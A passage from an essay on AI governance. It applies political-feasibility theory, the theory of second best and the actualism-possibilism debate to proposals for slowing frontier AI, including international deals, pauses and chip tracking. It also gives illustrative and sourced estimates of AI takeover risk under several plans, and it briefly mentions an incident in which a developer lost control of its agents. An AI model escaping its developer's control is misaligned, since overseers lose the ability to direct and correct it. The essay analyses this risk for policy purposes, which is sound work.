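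Buterin also favours measures that are worth having whoever is right, such as secure hardware, verified software and defences against pandemics. He doesn't claim that they would be enough if superintelligence is near. Outside scrutiny of frontier developers also has broad appeal. Plan A depends on it, Scher and colleagues begin their staged route to a treaty with transparency, Naam favours third-party audits, and Krier accepts that governments could demand much more openness from laboratories. Chip tracking is more contentious. Plan A and MIRI's treaty both need it, so it is worth developing for anyone who thinks some verified limit on AI will be necessary, but critics such as Naam see it as the start of the apparatus they want to prevent.

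## What makes a policy feasible, and for whom

A critic who calls an international halt infeasible may mean that no inspectors could enforce it, or only that no president would propose it. The first problem would be a reason for governments to drop the idea, while voters could respond to the second by looking for a different president. Philosophers have developed an account of political feasibility that distinguishes these objections, and it applies to AI policy with few changes.

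### Hard and soft limits

In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith begin with the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if people could actually bring it about. In *Understanding Political Feasibility*, Lawford-Smith (2012) turns this into a definition, using the example of a vineyard whose grapes will soon rot.

An outcome is feasible if and only if, within the relevant period, some agent has an available action with a greater than zero probability of producing it. Agents must include organised groups, because a fruit-pickers' union can pick a whole vineyard before the grapes spoil and one person cannot. A crowd of strangers does not count as an agent, even if it has enough people to do the picking, because it has no way of deciding as a group what to do.

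Hard limits are facts that make the probability zero. Some are permanent, such as the laws of logic and physics, and others hold for a particular time or agent. A building firm can't spend more money than it can raise. A person who speaks only English can't negotiate in Portuguese this afternoon, though she could in a few years if she took classes. The finer monitoring that Plan A needs faces a temporary hard limit because nobody has built the devices for it yet.

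Few serious proposals break a permanent hard limit. Lawford-Smith deliberately keeps this test weak, since a strict one would rule out good outcomes that people merely believed to be impossible. A few centuries ago, someone might have asked whether abolishing slavery was feasible, and it turned out to be. But a test that nearly every proposal passes does not help anyone choose between them, so she gives more weight to how feasible a proposal is than to whether it is feasible at all.

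Soft limits lower the probability without making it zero. They include the economic system, entrenched institutions, religion and culture, and the motives of other people. A socialist reform is possible in a capitalist economy, but it will meet more resistance there. For an outcome *O* and an actor *X*, the degree of feasibility is

*F*(*O*, *X*) = max *P*(*O* | *a*), over all actions *a* open to *X*,

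where *P*(*O* | *a*) is the probability that *O* comes about if *X* takes action *a*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a president who wants a treaty on AI could give a speech, with a 2% chance of success, send an envoy, with a 10% chance, or offer to open American data centres to inspection, with a 25% chance. The treaty's feasibility for the president is 25%, even if the president would never make the offer.

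The formula leaves out effort. Lawford-Smith imagines a husband who could stage his wife's favourite opera to save their marriage, though it would take all his time and money. Betting everything on black at a casino takes no effort, but the gambler is slightly more likely to lose the money than to double it. Likewise, a treaty that took up an entire presidency might be a more feasible way to slow AI than a voluntary pledge that takes an afternoon to sign.

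Feasibility in this sense also doesn't depend on whether the action is a good idea. In another of her examples, Stephanie can get Jonathan to run ten kilometres by threatening to put dairy products in his vegan meals. This makes the run feasible for Stephanie, but it doesn't mean she should make the threat. Feasibility is one consideration in a decision, alongside the value of the outcome and the risks of pursuing it. An unlikely outcome may be worth pursuing if it would be very good, and supporters of Plan A and supporters of a halt each believe this about the outcome they want.

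Finally, the outcome has to last. Lawford-Smith includes stability in her account, and it makes a large difference for AI. Plan A gives its deal a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the invented 25% above is the chance of getting such a deal started, the chance that it starts and is still in good order after ten years is 25% × 52%, or 13%.

### The answer depends on the actor

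Lawford-Smith observes that it was highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave the country. It was not very feasible for Australia to take them in, because that would have required Kim to open the border. Both statements are true because they concern different actors.

The same is true of a one-year pause in training larger AI models in the United States. All probabilities in this table are illustrative.

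| Actor | Best available action | Probability of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Congress and the president together | Pass a law and enforce it | 90% |
| The president alone | Issue an order and defend it in court | 50% |
| One frontier developer | Stop its own training and ask rivals to follow | 5% |
| A campaign group | Lobby both parties | 2% |

The difference between 90% and 50% depends on whose reluctance counts. In this account, an actor's own motives don't reduce feasibility, but everyone else's do. A hostile Senate majority therefore doesn't count when the actor is Congress and the president together. When the actor is the president alone, that majority does count and may well be the biggest obstacle. Whether a pause is feasible "for the United States" has no definite answer until someone says which part of the United States is supposed to act. Critics and advocates can make almost any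 policy look hopeless or easy by choosing a weak or strong actor.

The campaign group can raise the probability of a pause to 2%, but it might have been 1.9% without the group. The formula gives the highest probability an actor can reach, and most of that may have nothing to do with the actor. Lawford-Smith sets aside outcomes that would happen whatever anyone did, such as the sunrise, but many political outcomes also depend very little on what a small organisation does. Someone deciding whether to fund the group should care about the extra 0.1 percentage points, which may still be worth a great deal if the pause would save many lives.

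*Making sense of feasibility constraints. An agent-centered account* raises another objection to the leading accounts, that they describe feasibility from an observer's point of view although its practical purpose is to guide the person who has to act. This seems right about forecasts in particular. If a president hears that a treaty has little chance because she will probably never propose it, she learns what others expect her to do, but this doesn't help her decide whether to propose it.

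### What "humanity ought to" can mean

Much writing on ideal governance addresses humanity as a whole. Dafoe, for example, asks, "if we could sufficiently cooperate, what might we cooperate to build?" The formula cannot be applied to this "we", because humanity has no leader, no budget and no method of reaching decisions, and therefore no list of available actions.

Lawford-Smith excludes unorganised groups partly to avoid calling global carbon neutrality feasible just because every country could do its part if the others did theirs. Without that exclusion, a worldwide halt would be trivially feasible because every frontier developer could stop work, and the analysis would leave out the difficulty of getting them to stop together.

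Philosophers disagree about whether a group like this can have duties. Stephanie Collins argues that only groups with a procedure for making decisions can, which includes governments and companies but not humanity. Individuals, however, can have a duty to organise. If strangers on a beach see a swimmer in trouble whom none of them could save alone, each should take steps towards forming a group that can, perhaps by calling the others over or agreeing to follow whoever takes charge.

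Bill Wringe thinks that humanity as a whole can have obligations even though it is not an agent. In his view, those who bear an obligation need not be those who must respond to it, so the obligation to prevent a global catastrophe can fall on everyone collectively while individuals have to respond to it. Anne Schwenkenbecher accepts that people who aren't formally organised can hold a duty jointly, as passers-by might if together they could lift a car off a cyclist. But she thinks they must be able to act jointly, and she doubts that everyone on Earth can.

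The dispute matters less for AI policy than one might expect, because Collins and Wringe would both tell individuals to help create institutions that can act, and Schwenkenbecher's view is compatible with that advice. They would disagree about whom to blame if things went wrong. Wringe could say that humanity had failed in its obligation, whereas Collins would have to name the states and people who had failed to organise. Her approach is more useful to a policy adviser, who can address particular states and people but not humanity as a whole. On her approach, "Humanity ought to halt" becomes a set of narrower claims, for instance that the American and Chinese governments ought to open negotiations, and that researchers who understand verification ought to help them.

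Organising also changes what is feasible. In *AI 2040*, as Hamamoto describes it, most of the world joins an international body called the Consortium within a year of the first deal. Such a body could raise or lower a common limit on AI capabilities, which no single member could do. But even if the body could do this once it existed, creating it might not be feasible.

### Unwillingness and inability

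In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), David Estlund considers a man who dumps his household rubbish by the side of the road and pleads that he is too selfish to bring himself to stop. He is able to take it elsewhere, so his selfishness explains what he does without excusing it. Estlund argues that the same holds if everyone is equally selfish. A moral standard might therefore be correct even if human nature guarantees that nobody will ever meet it.

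If this is right, a government's unwillingness to adopt a policy does not refute the claim that it should. The claims that China will never accept inspectors and that no U.S. president will offer them are predictions about what governments will choose. Even if these predictions are accurate, they don't show that either government would be justified in refusing.

It is harder to judge a chief executive who says that her company can't stop because a rival would overtake it. She is able to stop her company, so if she means that she has no choice, her excuse is the same as the rubbish-dumper's. But she may be right about the race, since her rivals' motives are outside her control and count as a soft limit on what she can achieve. Whether she ought to stop then depends on what would be accomplished if her company stopped alone, which Estlund's argument does not settle.

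An adviser must still plan for people being unwilling to act. Estlund tells us what people are required to do, but an adviser also has to know what to expect of them. As Lawford-Smith puts it, relying on someone's cooperation would be foolish if we cannot communicate with him, have no influence over him and have no reason to expect him to help. An Australian official should not book flights for refugees just because Kim Jong-un could choose to open the border. But the official should not report that opening it is impossible either, since the obstacle is Kim's unwillingness. That report would discourage people from looking for ways to change his mind.

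Deciding what to recommend is harder when the adviser's own client is unreliable. For example, advisers may have to decide whether to recommend a pause that their government will probably announce and then abandon after three months. Moral philosophers disagree about whether to plan around one's own predictable failures, and the answer affects whether part of a policy is better than none.

*Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* raises a deeper objection to the formula. The formula assumes that the relevant people try, so it leaves out whatever stops them from trying. A president who has never heard that inspectors could monitor a data centre will not propose a treaty that depends on such monitoring, even though she is able to propose one and is not refusing out of selfishness. Many ordinary judgements about what is politically realistic concern obstacles like this.

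Lawford-Smith makes an exception for severe phobias, compulsions and similar conditions, which would defeat a person who did try, but not for ignorance. The simplest fix is to ask what is feasible for a different actor. A treaty may be quite feasible for an adviser who can brief the president, and for that adviser the president's ignorance is a soft limit that an hour's conversation might remove. Stein-Perlman's affordances are useful to a planner for the same reason, since they identify cases where the main obstacle is that nobody has made the suggestion.

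### Conditions for an agreement on AI

An international agreement is an outcome that no country can bring about alone, so for each country the soft limits consist largely of the other countries. Dafoe conjectured in 2018 that states are more likely to cooperate on transformative AI when six conditions hold:

- They all see a strong interest in an agreement and can gain little by acting alone.
- They otherwise trust each other.
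- They agree on what compliance would consist of, which is easier if the agreement is simple, appealing and stable.
- They can verify compliance easily, publicly and quickly.
- A state would not suffer badly if another cheated.
- Cheating would bring little benefit.

At the time he thought AI compared badly with other fields on terms, verification and both aspects of cheating. He was more hopeful about shared interest, if governments came to see unrestricted racing as a threat to human existence. He was also fairly hopeful about trust, because relations between China and the West were cooperative by the standards of earlier arms races.

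There is little sign that trust has grown, and the United States has since restricted sales of advanced chips to China. But trust may not be necessary. In the interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo prefers a comparison with the Second World War. The United States and the Soviet Union had been close to enemies, yet their staffs planned the war together in constant contact while Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. He expects a real version of Plan A to look more like this than like a single signing ceremony. The comparison makes the plan look somewhat more feasible than it is, since both countries were fighting an enemy that had declared war on them, and no event involving AI has given the United States and China a comparable reason to cooperate.

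Restraint therefore has to depend more on shared interest. Kokotajlo argues that this interest should be stronger than it was for nuclear weapons. Warheads are very unlikely to turn on the country that owns them, and a president can't use them to become a dictator at home. Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence could create both dangers, so even the country in the lead has a selfish reason to restrain itself. Hamamoto notes that Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, so officials are at least willing to hear this argument, though his testimony is weak evidence that they agree with it.

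Dafoe hopes for terms that are simple, appealing and stable, but it may not be possible to achieve all three. Nobody has yet designed an agreement that clearly combines the simplicity of MIRI's halt with the appeal of Plan A's supervised progress.

Verification has improved most, at least in theory. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's claims that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare, and that the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion. Monitoring might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. If so, money is not a serious obstacle. But these estimates come from the plan's own proponents, depend on equipment that still needs development, and apply to chips. Verifying a ban on research, as MIRI proposes, would be much harder because researchers don't need to work in data centres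 that use as much electricity as a city.

The danger from cheating depends on how a country cheats. If Plan A is right, a hidden project would be slow enough to give inspectors plenty of time to find it. But a country that openly withdrew from a deal and kept its data centres could become dangerous within months. Dafoe also hoped for a period in which everyone could predict that the next AI systems would not be transformative. The median expert in a survey he cited gave about a 10% chance that AI would surpass all humans at all tasks within a decade. But Kokotajlo's median forecast now puts the full automation of AI research only about two years away, and negotiators in late 2026 could not safely assume that he is wrong.

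If a small lead in AI could bring enormous wealth or military power, countries would also be tempted to cheat by secretly taking one. Plan A would keep the open projects far ahead of any hidden one, but this reduces the temptation only for governments that expect the open projects to stay ahead.

Dafoe's conditions for cooperation look better in late 2026 than in 2018 for verification, possibly better for shared interest, and no better for the rest. Dafoe offered them as conjectures and did not weight them, so we can't calculate a probability from them, but they do help in choosing what kind of cooperation to attempt. Dafoe considered an international agency that only set safety standards almost certainly worth pursuing and feasible. More powerful agencies would check compliance and authorise sanctions, enforce the rules themselves or, in the most ambitious version, take control of the dangerous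 technology away from the great powers. Each added power gives states more reason to worry about trust and about who runs the agency.

### Planning for several levels of political will

Planners rarely know how much governments and companies will be willing to sacrifice, so some prepare for several possibilities. Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sorts these possibilities by political will. *AI 2040*, which he later wrote with five others, reuses several of the letters with partly different meanings.

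In his Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled advance. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, governments do little, but the leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety, then hands the work over to AI systems quickly and perhaps clumsily. In Plan D, only a small team inside a company works on safety, with limited computing power and little support from management. It tries to get useful research out of the AI and prepare a plausibly safe handover. Plan E involves almost no dedicated safety effort.

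Increases in political will therefore add very uneven amounts of time. Plan A provides at least thirteen times as much time as Plan C. Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

To get an overall risk, multiply the probability of each plan by the risk under it and add the results:

*R* = *p*₁*r*₁ + *p*₂*r*₂ + … + *p*₅*r*₅

In the table, the risks for Plans A and E are Greenblatt's. Every other number is illustrative.

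| Plan | Probability (illustrative) | Risk of takeover | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 7% (Greenblatt) | 0.7% |
| B | 10% | 20% (illustrative) | 2.0% |
| C | 20% | 35% (illustrative) | 7.0% |
| D | 30% | 55% (illustrative) | 16.5% |
| E | 30% | 75% (Greenblatt) | 22.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 48.7% |

Better safety methods can reduce the total risk by lowering the risk under a plan, and greater political will can reduce it by making a safer plan more likely. Lowering the risk under a plan by *d* reduces the total by *pd*, where *p* is the probability of that plan. Moving a probability of *q* from a dangerous plan to a safer one reduces the total by *q* times the difference between their risks.

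On these numbers, eliminating the risk under Plan A would reduce the total risk by only 0.7 percentage points, while cutting the risk under Plan D from 55% to 45% would reduce it by 3 points. Campaigners could achieve the same 3-point reduction by raising political will enough to move 15 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan C, or about 4.4 points from Plan E to Plan A, so a small chance of a large political change can be worth as much as a fairly large chance of a modest one.

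Greenblatt concludes that effort should go mainly to advancing Plans C and D, and he stresses the importance of the staff and leaders of AI companies. The sum shows why someone might think so, since these plans are fairly likely and dangerous, and someone in them would use a better safety method. Plan E contributes even more risk in the table, but nobody there is ready to use the method, so Greenblatt recommends trying to raise political will instead.

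The sum leaves out costs, so it does not prove him right. If lobbying that moves 5 points from E to A costs the same as research that lowers the risk under D by 10 points, the lobbying is slightly better, at 3.4 points against 3. If the lobbying costs twice as much, the research is clearly better. The answer also depends on who is acting. An engineer at a frontier developer and a former senator can take very different actions, and the same campaign may be feasible for only one of them.

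The two kinds of effort also affect each other. If campaigners halve the probability of Plan D, safety work that is useful only under Plan D loses half its value. But some safety research produces convincing demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, which might persuade a government to do more. A planner who treats the two as separate will overvalue the first kind of research and undervalue the second.

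The supplement to *AI 2040* that Hamamoto reproduces gives its authors' own estimates, which allow a similar calculation. Each risk below is 100% minus Lifland's estimated chance of avoiding a takeover. The odds are the ranges of estimates from five of the authors, including Greenblatt. The time is measured from when AI can automate coding to when AI could take over.

| Plan in *AI 2040* | Time | Risk of takeover | Odds that it happens |
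|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China's programme | About 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends its lead | About 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |

If we take the middle of each range as an illustration, the probabilities add up to 89.5%. The remaining 10.5% covers other possibilities, including a halt. The five plans contribute about 54.5 percentage points of risk, and the race accounts for just over half of that. Making the race 10 points less risky would lower the overall risk by 3.75 points. To achieve the same reduction, persuasion would have to move 8 points of probability from the race to Plan A, nearly doubling Plan A's chances.

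Lifland's estimates imply that a little extra political will doesn't help much. He estimates that domestic regulation is only 5 points safer than leaving the leading company to spend its lead, while a verified international deal is 27 points safer than domestic regulation. If he is right, most of the benefit comes from the most difficult step, the international deal.

These numbers should not carry too much weight. Greenblatt's 7% takeover risk for his own Plan A is a quarter of Lifland's 28%, perhaps partly because Lifland considers an attempt that a government might carry out badly. Plans also differ in ways that takeover risk doesn't capture. Hamamoto reports that Lifland gives a 42% chance of a great future under Plan A and 10% under a race. Lifland evidently expects something else to go wrong in many of the cases where humans avoid a takeover.

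### What the forecast for Plan A depends on

The 5–20% forecast for Plan A "or something like it" covers both whether anyone attempts the plan and whether the attempt works, so very different situations can produce the same figure. For example, the forecast would be 10% if the US government had a 12.5% chance of making a serious attempt and a serious attempt had an 80% chance of leading to a working deal. It would also be 10% if those chances were 50% and 20%.

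The published range is compatible with both the 80% figure and the 20% figure. At 80%, the plan is highly feasible for the US government, and an advocate who believes that figure should concentrate on persuading Washington. At 20%, the plan is not very feasible, so an advocate should work on the obstacles that would make the attempt fail, perhaps China's objections or the lack of monitoring devices.

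Astral Codex Ten calls the scenario's president a "hypothetical wise statesman", but a forecast must also account for less wise presidents and for the chance that China refuses. Even if China's acceptance is plausible, its probability could easily be below one half.

Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, before the president in the scenario proposes the deal. A deal could come earlier than in the scenario, or automation later than he forecasts, but anyone who shares his timelines should consider a plan that waits for the next president less feasible.

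The probability also depends heavily on how loosely one reads "something like it". Some readers would consider a treaty that limited training but kept research secret similar to Plan A, while others would say it lacked half the plan's safeguards. A looser reading raises the probability but lowers the expected benefit, so combining the upper end of the range with the safety estimates for the full plan would overstate the benefit.

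The forecast also changes as people learn more. Kokotajlo has already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, according to Lawfare, which interviewed him for a podcast.

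## When part of the best policy is worse than none of it

Some policies only work in combination, and a government that adopts one part without the others can end up worse off than if it had done nothing. So if a president can't carry out all of Plan A, carrying out as much of it as she can might be a mistake.

### The theorem of second best

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general result about this in 1956. Any goal, such as a society's economic welfare, reaches its maximum only when certain conditions all hold. If an obstacle rules out one of them, meeting all the others will not in general produce the best result still available, and meeting one more of them may make things worse.

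In this invented example, a town buys cement from factories that pollute the air. Each tonne costs $20 to make and does another $20 of damage to the neighbours. At a price of *p* dollars, customers buy 100 − *p* tonnes. If many firms compete, the price falls to $20 and they sell 80 tonnes. This is too much, because some buyers value the cement at less than the $40 it costs when the damage is included. A pollution tax of $20 a tonne solves the problem. But if a single firm owns all the factories, it restricts output to keep the price high. It already makes too little cement, and the same tax makes it produce even less.

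| Market | Without the tax | With the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Competing firms | 80 tonnes, net benefit $1,600 | 60 tonnes, net benefit $1,800 |
| One monopolist | 40 tonnes, net benefit $1,600 | 30 tonnes, net benefit $1,350 |

Net benefit is the value of the cement to its buyers, minus the cost of making it and the damage from pollution. The tax raises net benefit by $200 in the competitive market but lowers it by $250 under the monopoly, because there two faults partly offset each other and the tax corrects only one. A government that could not break up the monopoly would do better to pay the polluter a subsidy of $40 a tonne, a policy that would be hard to arrive at by studying an ideal market.

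Nothing in the proof is specific to economics, as Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, points out. Lipsey and Lancaster start with a quantity to maximise, *F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), and a constraint, *G*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = 0, that limits which combinations of the variables are possible. At the best point, every pair of variables satisfies

(∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ) / (∂*F*/∂*x*ⱼ) = (∂*G*/∂*x*ᵢ) / (∂*G*/∂*x*ⱼ).

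The left side is the rate at which it would be worth trading one variable for the other, and the right side is the rate the constraint allows. If an obstacle keeps one pair from satisfying the equation, the best remaining point will generally violate it for other pairs too.

Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, stresses that the result concerns these rates of exchange, so it doesn't show that every feature of the best achievable state must differ from the ideal. The result also fails when both the goal and the constraint are separable, which roughly means that each variable's contribution doesn't depend on the levels of the others. The cement tax is not separable from the structure of the market, since its effect depends on how many firms there are.

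Lipsey and Lancaster meant only that the rules for an ideal economy are no guide to reforming a flawed one piece by piece. Some readers take the theorem as advice to do nothing until somebody has worked out the entire second-best plan, but Lipsey (2017) replies in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules* that he would never have given policy advice if he had believed this.

He does think that a policymaker who has no idea which direction to move in should stay put. Suppose the loss from a bad policy is the square of its distance from the best one, and the present policy is 3 units away. A one-unit step cuts the loss from 9 to 4 if it goes in the right direction and raises it to 16 if it goes in the wrong one. If the two are equally likely, taking the step raises the average loss to 10. This argument is weaker for AI, because developers go on building more capable systems whether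 or not a government acts, so if it does nothing, the situation still changes in a direction the developers choose.

### Comparing options without knowing the ideal

If closeness to the ideal is a poor guide, policymakers may not need the ideal at all, as Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). Knowing the best option doesn't tell us how to rank the rest. Someone who prefers red wine to white may prefer either to a mixture, even though the mixture is closer to red than white wine is. We also don't need to know the best option to compare two others. We can find out whether Kilimanjaro is taller than Mount McKinley by measuring both, and knowing that Everest is the tallest mountain doesn't help. Likewise, a legislator choosing between two AI bills can find out which would leave people safer without having an opinion on the perfect treaty.

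Gerald Gaus answered in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) that this works only if improvements keep leading to further improvements. When institutions affect one another, the possible arrangements of society are like a mountain range with peaks of different heights. A climber in fog who always walks uphill may end up on top of a foothill. To get higher she would first have to go down, and she has no reason to unless she knows there is a higher peak.

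Eli Lifland's estimates of takeover risk, given earlier, show how this could happen with AI. A government that took each improvement as it came might move from a race (75%) to letting the leading company use its lead to work on safety (60%), then to domestic regulation (55%), then to sabotaging China's programme (50%). Each step would reduce the risk, but the last would probably put the verified international deal (28%) out of reach, because China's leaders would have little reason to trust a country that had just sabotaged them.

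Sen could reply that a good comparison includes what each option leads to. If domestic regulation leaves a one-in-four chance of a deal later, and sabotage leaves none, the overall risk under regulation is 0.75 × 55% + 0.25 × 28%, or about 48%, which makes regulation the better option. Sen would be right, but he would be conceding much of what Gaus wanted, because nobody could calculate this risk without having thought about the deal.

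Gaus was cautious about heading for the highest peak because we understand arrangements close to our own much better than distant ones. The peak may turn out to be lower than it looked, or not to exist, while the losses on the way down are certain. This caution applies to Plan A, since nobody has lived under a verified slowdown of AI.

### Beginning a course one will not finish

The outcome of a choice may depend on what the person who makes it does next. In 1986 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed this problem using the case of Professor Procrastinate. The case is a version of an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces to Holly Smith.

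A journal invites a professor to review a book. He is the best person to do it and he has the time. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. The second best is that he declines and someone less qualified writes it. The worst is that he accepts and the book gets no review. If he accepted, the worst outcome would happen, because he would keep putting off the review even though nothing prevented him from writing it.

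*Possibilists* hold that he ought to accept, since accepting is part of the best course open to him. *Actualists* hold that he ought to decline, because the outcome would be better if he declined than if he accepted. Both can agree that he is able to write the review.

The consequences favor actualism, because possibilists must say that the professor ought to accept even though accepting would bring about the worst outcome, however much harm an unwritten review would do. A friend who knew him well would surely tell him to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, replies that good advice can be false. If hundreds of lives depend on a child turning right, and the child always does the opposite of what he is told, we should tell him to turn left, though he ought to turn right. Possibilists can add that if the professor is not going to write the review, he ought to decline, which gives a practical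 adviser most of what she wanted from actualism.

Possibilists object that actualism lets people escape their obligations by having bad characters. In the encyclopedia's example, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could kill nobody. Actualists seem committed to saying that he ought to kill someone today. A government could abuse the same reasoning to argue that it should not sign a treaty because it would only break it.

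Jackson and Pargetter, who were actualists, accepted that Procrastinate ought to decline, and also that he ought to accept and write the review. In a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, they explain that he can still do everything he ought to do. If he accepted and wrote the review, he would no longer have a reason to decline, because that reason was that he wouldn't write it. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) sides with them on how to value an option, but regards the further dispute about which options to compare as merely verbal. Everyone can agree that a poor option is better than what the agent would otherwise do, and that an even better option is available.

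An adviser can therefore tell a government that it ought to adopt a pause and keep it, and also that it should not announce one it is going to abandon. She should then ask whether the government can make itself more reliable. The encyclopedia describes Apathetic Andy, who could give money to charity tomorrow whether he spends tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer, but who would give only if he read Singer. Possibilists must permit the video games, since he could give the money either way, while actualists require him to read Singer. By the actualists' reasoning, a government that would keep a pause written into law, but would drop one it had only announced, ought to pass the law.

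Philosophers known as *securitists* take an intermediate position that fits this case well. They ask what the agent can make sure of now. If a firm decision today would be enough to get the review written, Procrastinate should make that decision and accept. Otherwise, he should decline.

All of this concerns an agent's own future choices. When a pause would fail because rivals carry on, a possibilist has no more reason than an actualist to recommend pausing alone, since the agent cannot make the rivals' choices. It would be different if the agent were humanity as a whole, which could certainly complete the best course but has no way to decide on it.

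### The debate about a partial pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. People who shared a view of the danger then disagreed about whether to campaign for a pause, largely because they made different predictions about the campaign's effects.

Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready* (2023) distinguished the pause he wanted from those he thought a campaign might produce. If everyone shared his views, the world would pause immediately. Regulation would stop general improvements in AI capabilities, the building of more chips for large training runs, and research into better training methods. Developers could resume once it was clear how to go somewhat further at negligible risk, and would pause again before going beyond that. This might last for decades.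 Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI. But the pause he described would have stopped both companies' main work.

He feared a partial pause. Some countries might pause while researchers moved to countries that had not. Governments might temporarily ban large training runs but let companies go on accumulating chips and improving their methods. Or the rules might be so weak that only conscientious developers followed them, leaving AI development to people who worried less. He found it much harder to say whether any of these would be good.

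#### Stockpiled computing power

A ban that covers only training runs lets chips and better training methods accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that the world's stock of AI chips doubles each year, while better methods make each chip three times as effective, in line with the estimate Scher and colleagues cite. After a two-year ban, developers would have four times as many chips and could use each of them nine times as effectively, so the first training run after the ban could be 36 times as powerful as the last one before it. Without the ban, developers would have made the same increase gradually over the two years, and might have noticed problems on the way.

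A participant in the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay from the same debate, argues that progress may only partly catch up after a pause. Powerful AI would then arrive later, but the final period before it arrives would be shorter. This matters if safety research is most productive in that final period, when researchers can study systems much like the dangerous ones. A badly designed pause would then trade more productive research time for less productive time.

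Including chips in the pause would prevent much of this. But a reader of Karnofsky's essay doubted that the public would support such a pause, because if it lasted more than ten years it would probably dismantle companies like Nvidia. If the reader is right, legislators are most likely to drop the pause on chips, and the rest of the policy isn't safe without it.

No government had ordered a general pause on training by autumn 2026, so nobody has seen what happens when one ends. OpenAI's two-week pause on some of its training that August was too short and too narrow to show this. The best sign that the worry is sound is that supporters of restraint have since built their proposals around it. MIRI's treaty adds limits on research and chips, and Plan A has its reversibility principle, so neither relies only on a ban on large training runs.

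#### Less careful rivals

The other argument was that a pause would favour the least responsible developers, because they would ignore it. How much this matters depends on how close they are to the leader. If leads are only months long, as Scher and colleagues and Greenblatt estimate, a leader that stopped for a year would probably lose its lead. Developers evidently worry about this too. In February 2026 Anthropic reportedly weakened its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, so that it would do so only if it had a significant lead.

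The argument also assumes that whoever pauses is more careful than whoever overtakes them. The Hugging Face incident, in which a leading American developer lost control of its agents, makes this less obvious. If the leader is not much more careful than its rivals, the world loses little when a rival overtakes it. One incident can't establish how careful each company is, but it weakens the assumption that the present leaders should stay ahead.

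### How likely others must be to follow

Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 30% if nobody pauses, 10% if every developer pauses, and 35% if only the most careful one does. These numbers, and the others in this example, are illustrative. If the careful developer pauses first and the others follow with probability *q*, the risk is

10%·*q* + 35%·(1 − *q*) = 35% − 25%·*q*.

This is below 30% only if *q* is greater than 20%. In general, let *N* be the risk with no pause, *A* the risk if all pause, and *C* the risk if the careful developer pauses alone. When *C* is greater than *N* and *N* is greater than *A*, pausing first pays if

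*q* > (*C* − *N*) / (*C* − *A*).

The numerator is the penalty for pausing alone. The denominator is that penalty plus the benefit of a joint pause.

| Situation | Nobody pauses | All pause | Careful developer alone | *q* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 30% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Rivals are far more reckless | 30% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Rivals are almost as careful | 30% | 10% | 31% | about 5% |
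| Joint pauses often collapse | 30% | 25% | 35% | 50% |
| Racing is more dangerous | 60% | 10% | 65% | about 9% |

The fourth row shows the effect of stockpiled chips. If a joint pause collapses, developers race with more computing power, and the risk is 40%. If half of all joint pauses collapse this way, the average risk when everyone pauses is 25% rather than 10%. The careful developer then needs much better odds that the others will follow to justify pausing, even though the danger of pausing alone has not changed.

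Someone who thinks every risk in a given row is ten times smaller will get the same threshold, because only the ratio of penalty to benefit matters. People who disagree widely about how dangerous AI is could therefore agree on how likely others must be to follow. They might still disagree about whether to pause, because a pause also costs money and delays useful products, and a smaller reduction in risk is less likely to justify that.

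The calculation so far assumes that a joint pause is impossible unless the careful developer pauses first. If waiting leaves a 10% chance that everyone agrees to stop together, the risk from waiting is 28% rather than 30%, and *q* has to exceed 28%. A developer should therefore require a higher *q* before pausing early if doing so would mean giving up a promising negotiation.

In 2023, Karnofsky compared two partial pauses qualitatively. He thought a congressional moratorium on training runs larger than those for the biggest models of the time would probably be good, even with weak enforcement, no international agreement and no limits on chips. It would show other countries that the United States took the threat seriously, so he was hopeful that enforcement and international progress would follow. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next party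 in power was likely to reverse it. He had little confidence in either judgement.

With the starting figures, his verdicts make sense if the law has, say, a 30% chance of getting others to follow and the order a 5% chance. The risk would then be 27.5% under the law and about 34% under the order. The order is also a case of Procrastinate's problem. If the agent is the United States, it is starting a course that it could finish but won't. If the agent is the president who signs the order, her successor's decision is outside her control, and even a possibilist would tell her to take it into account.

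### Partial measures that carry no penalty

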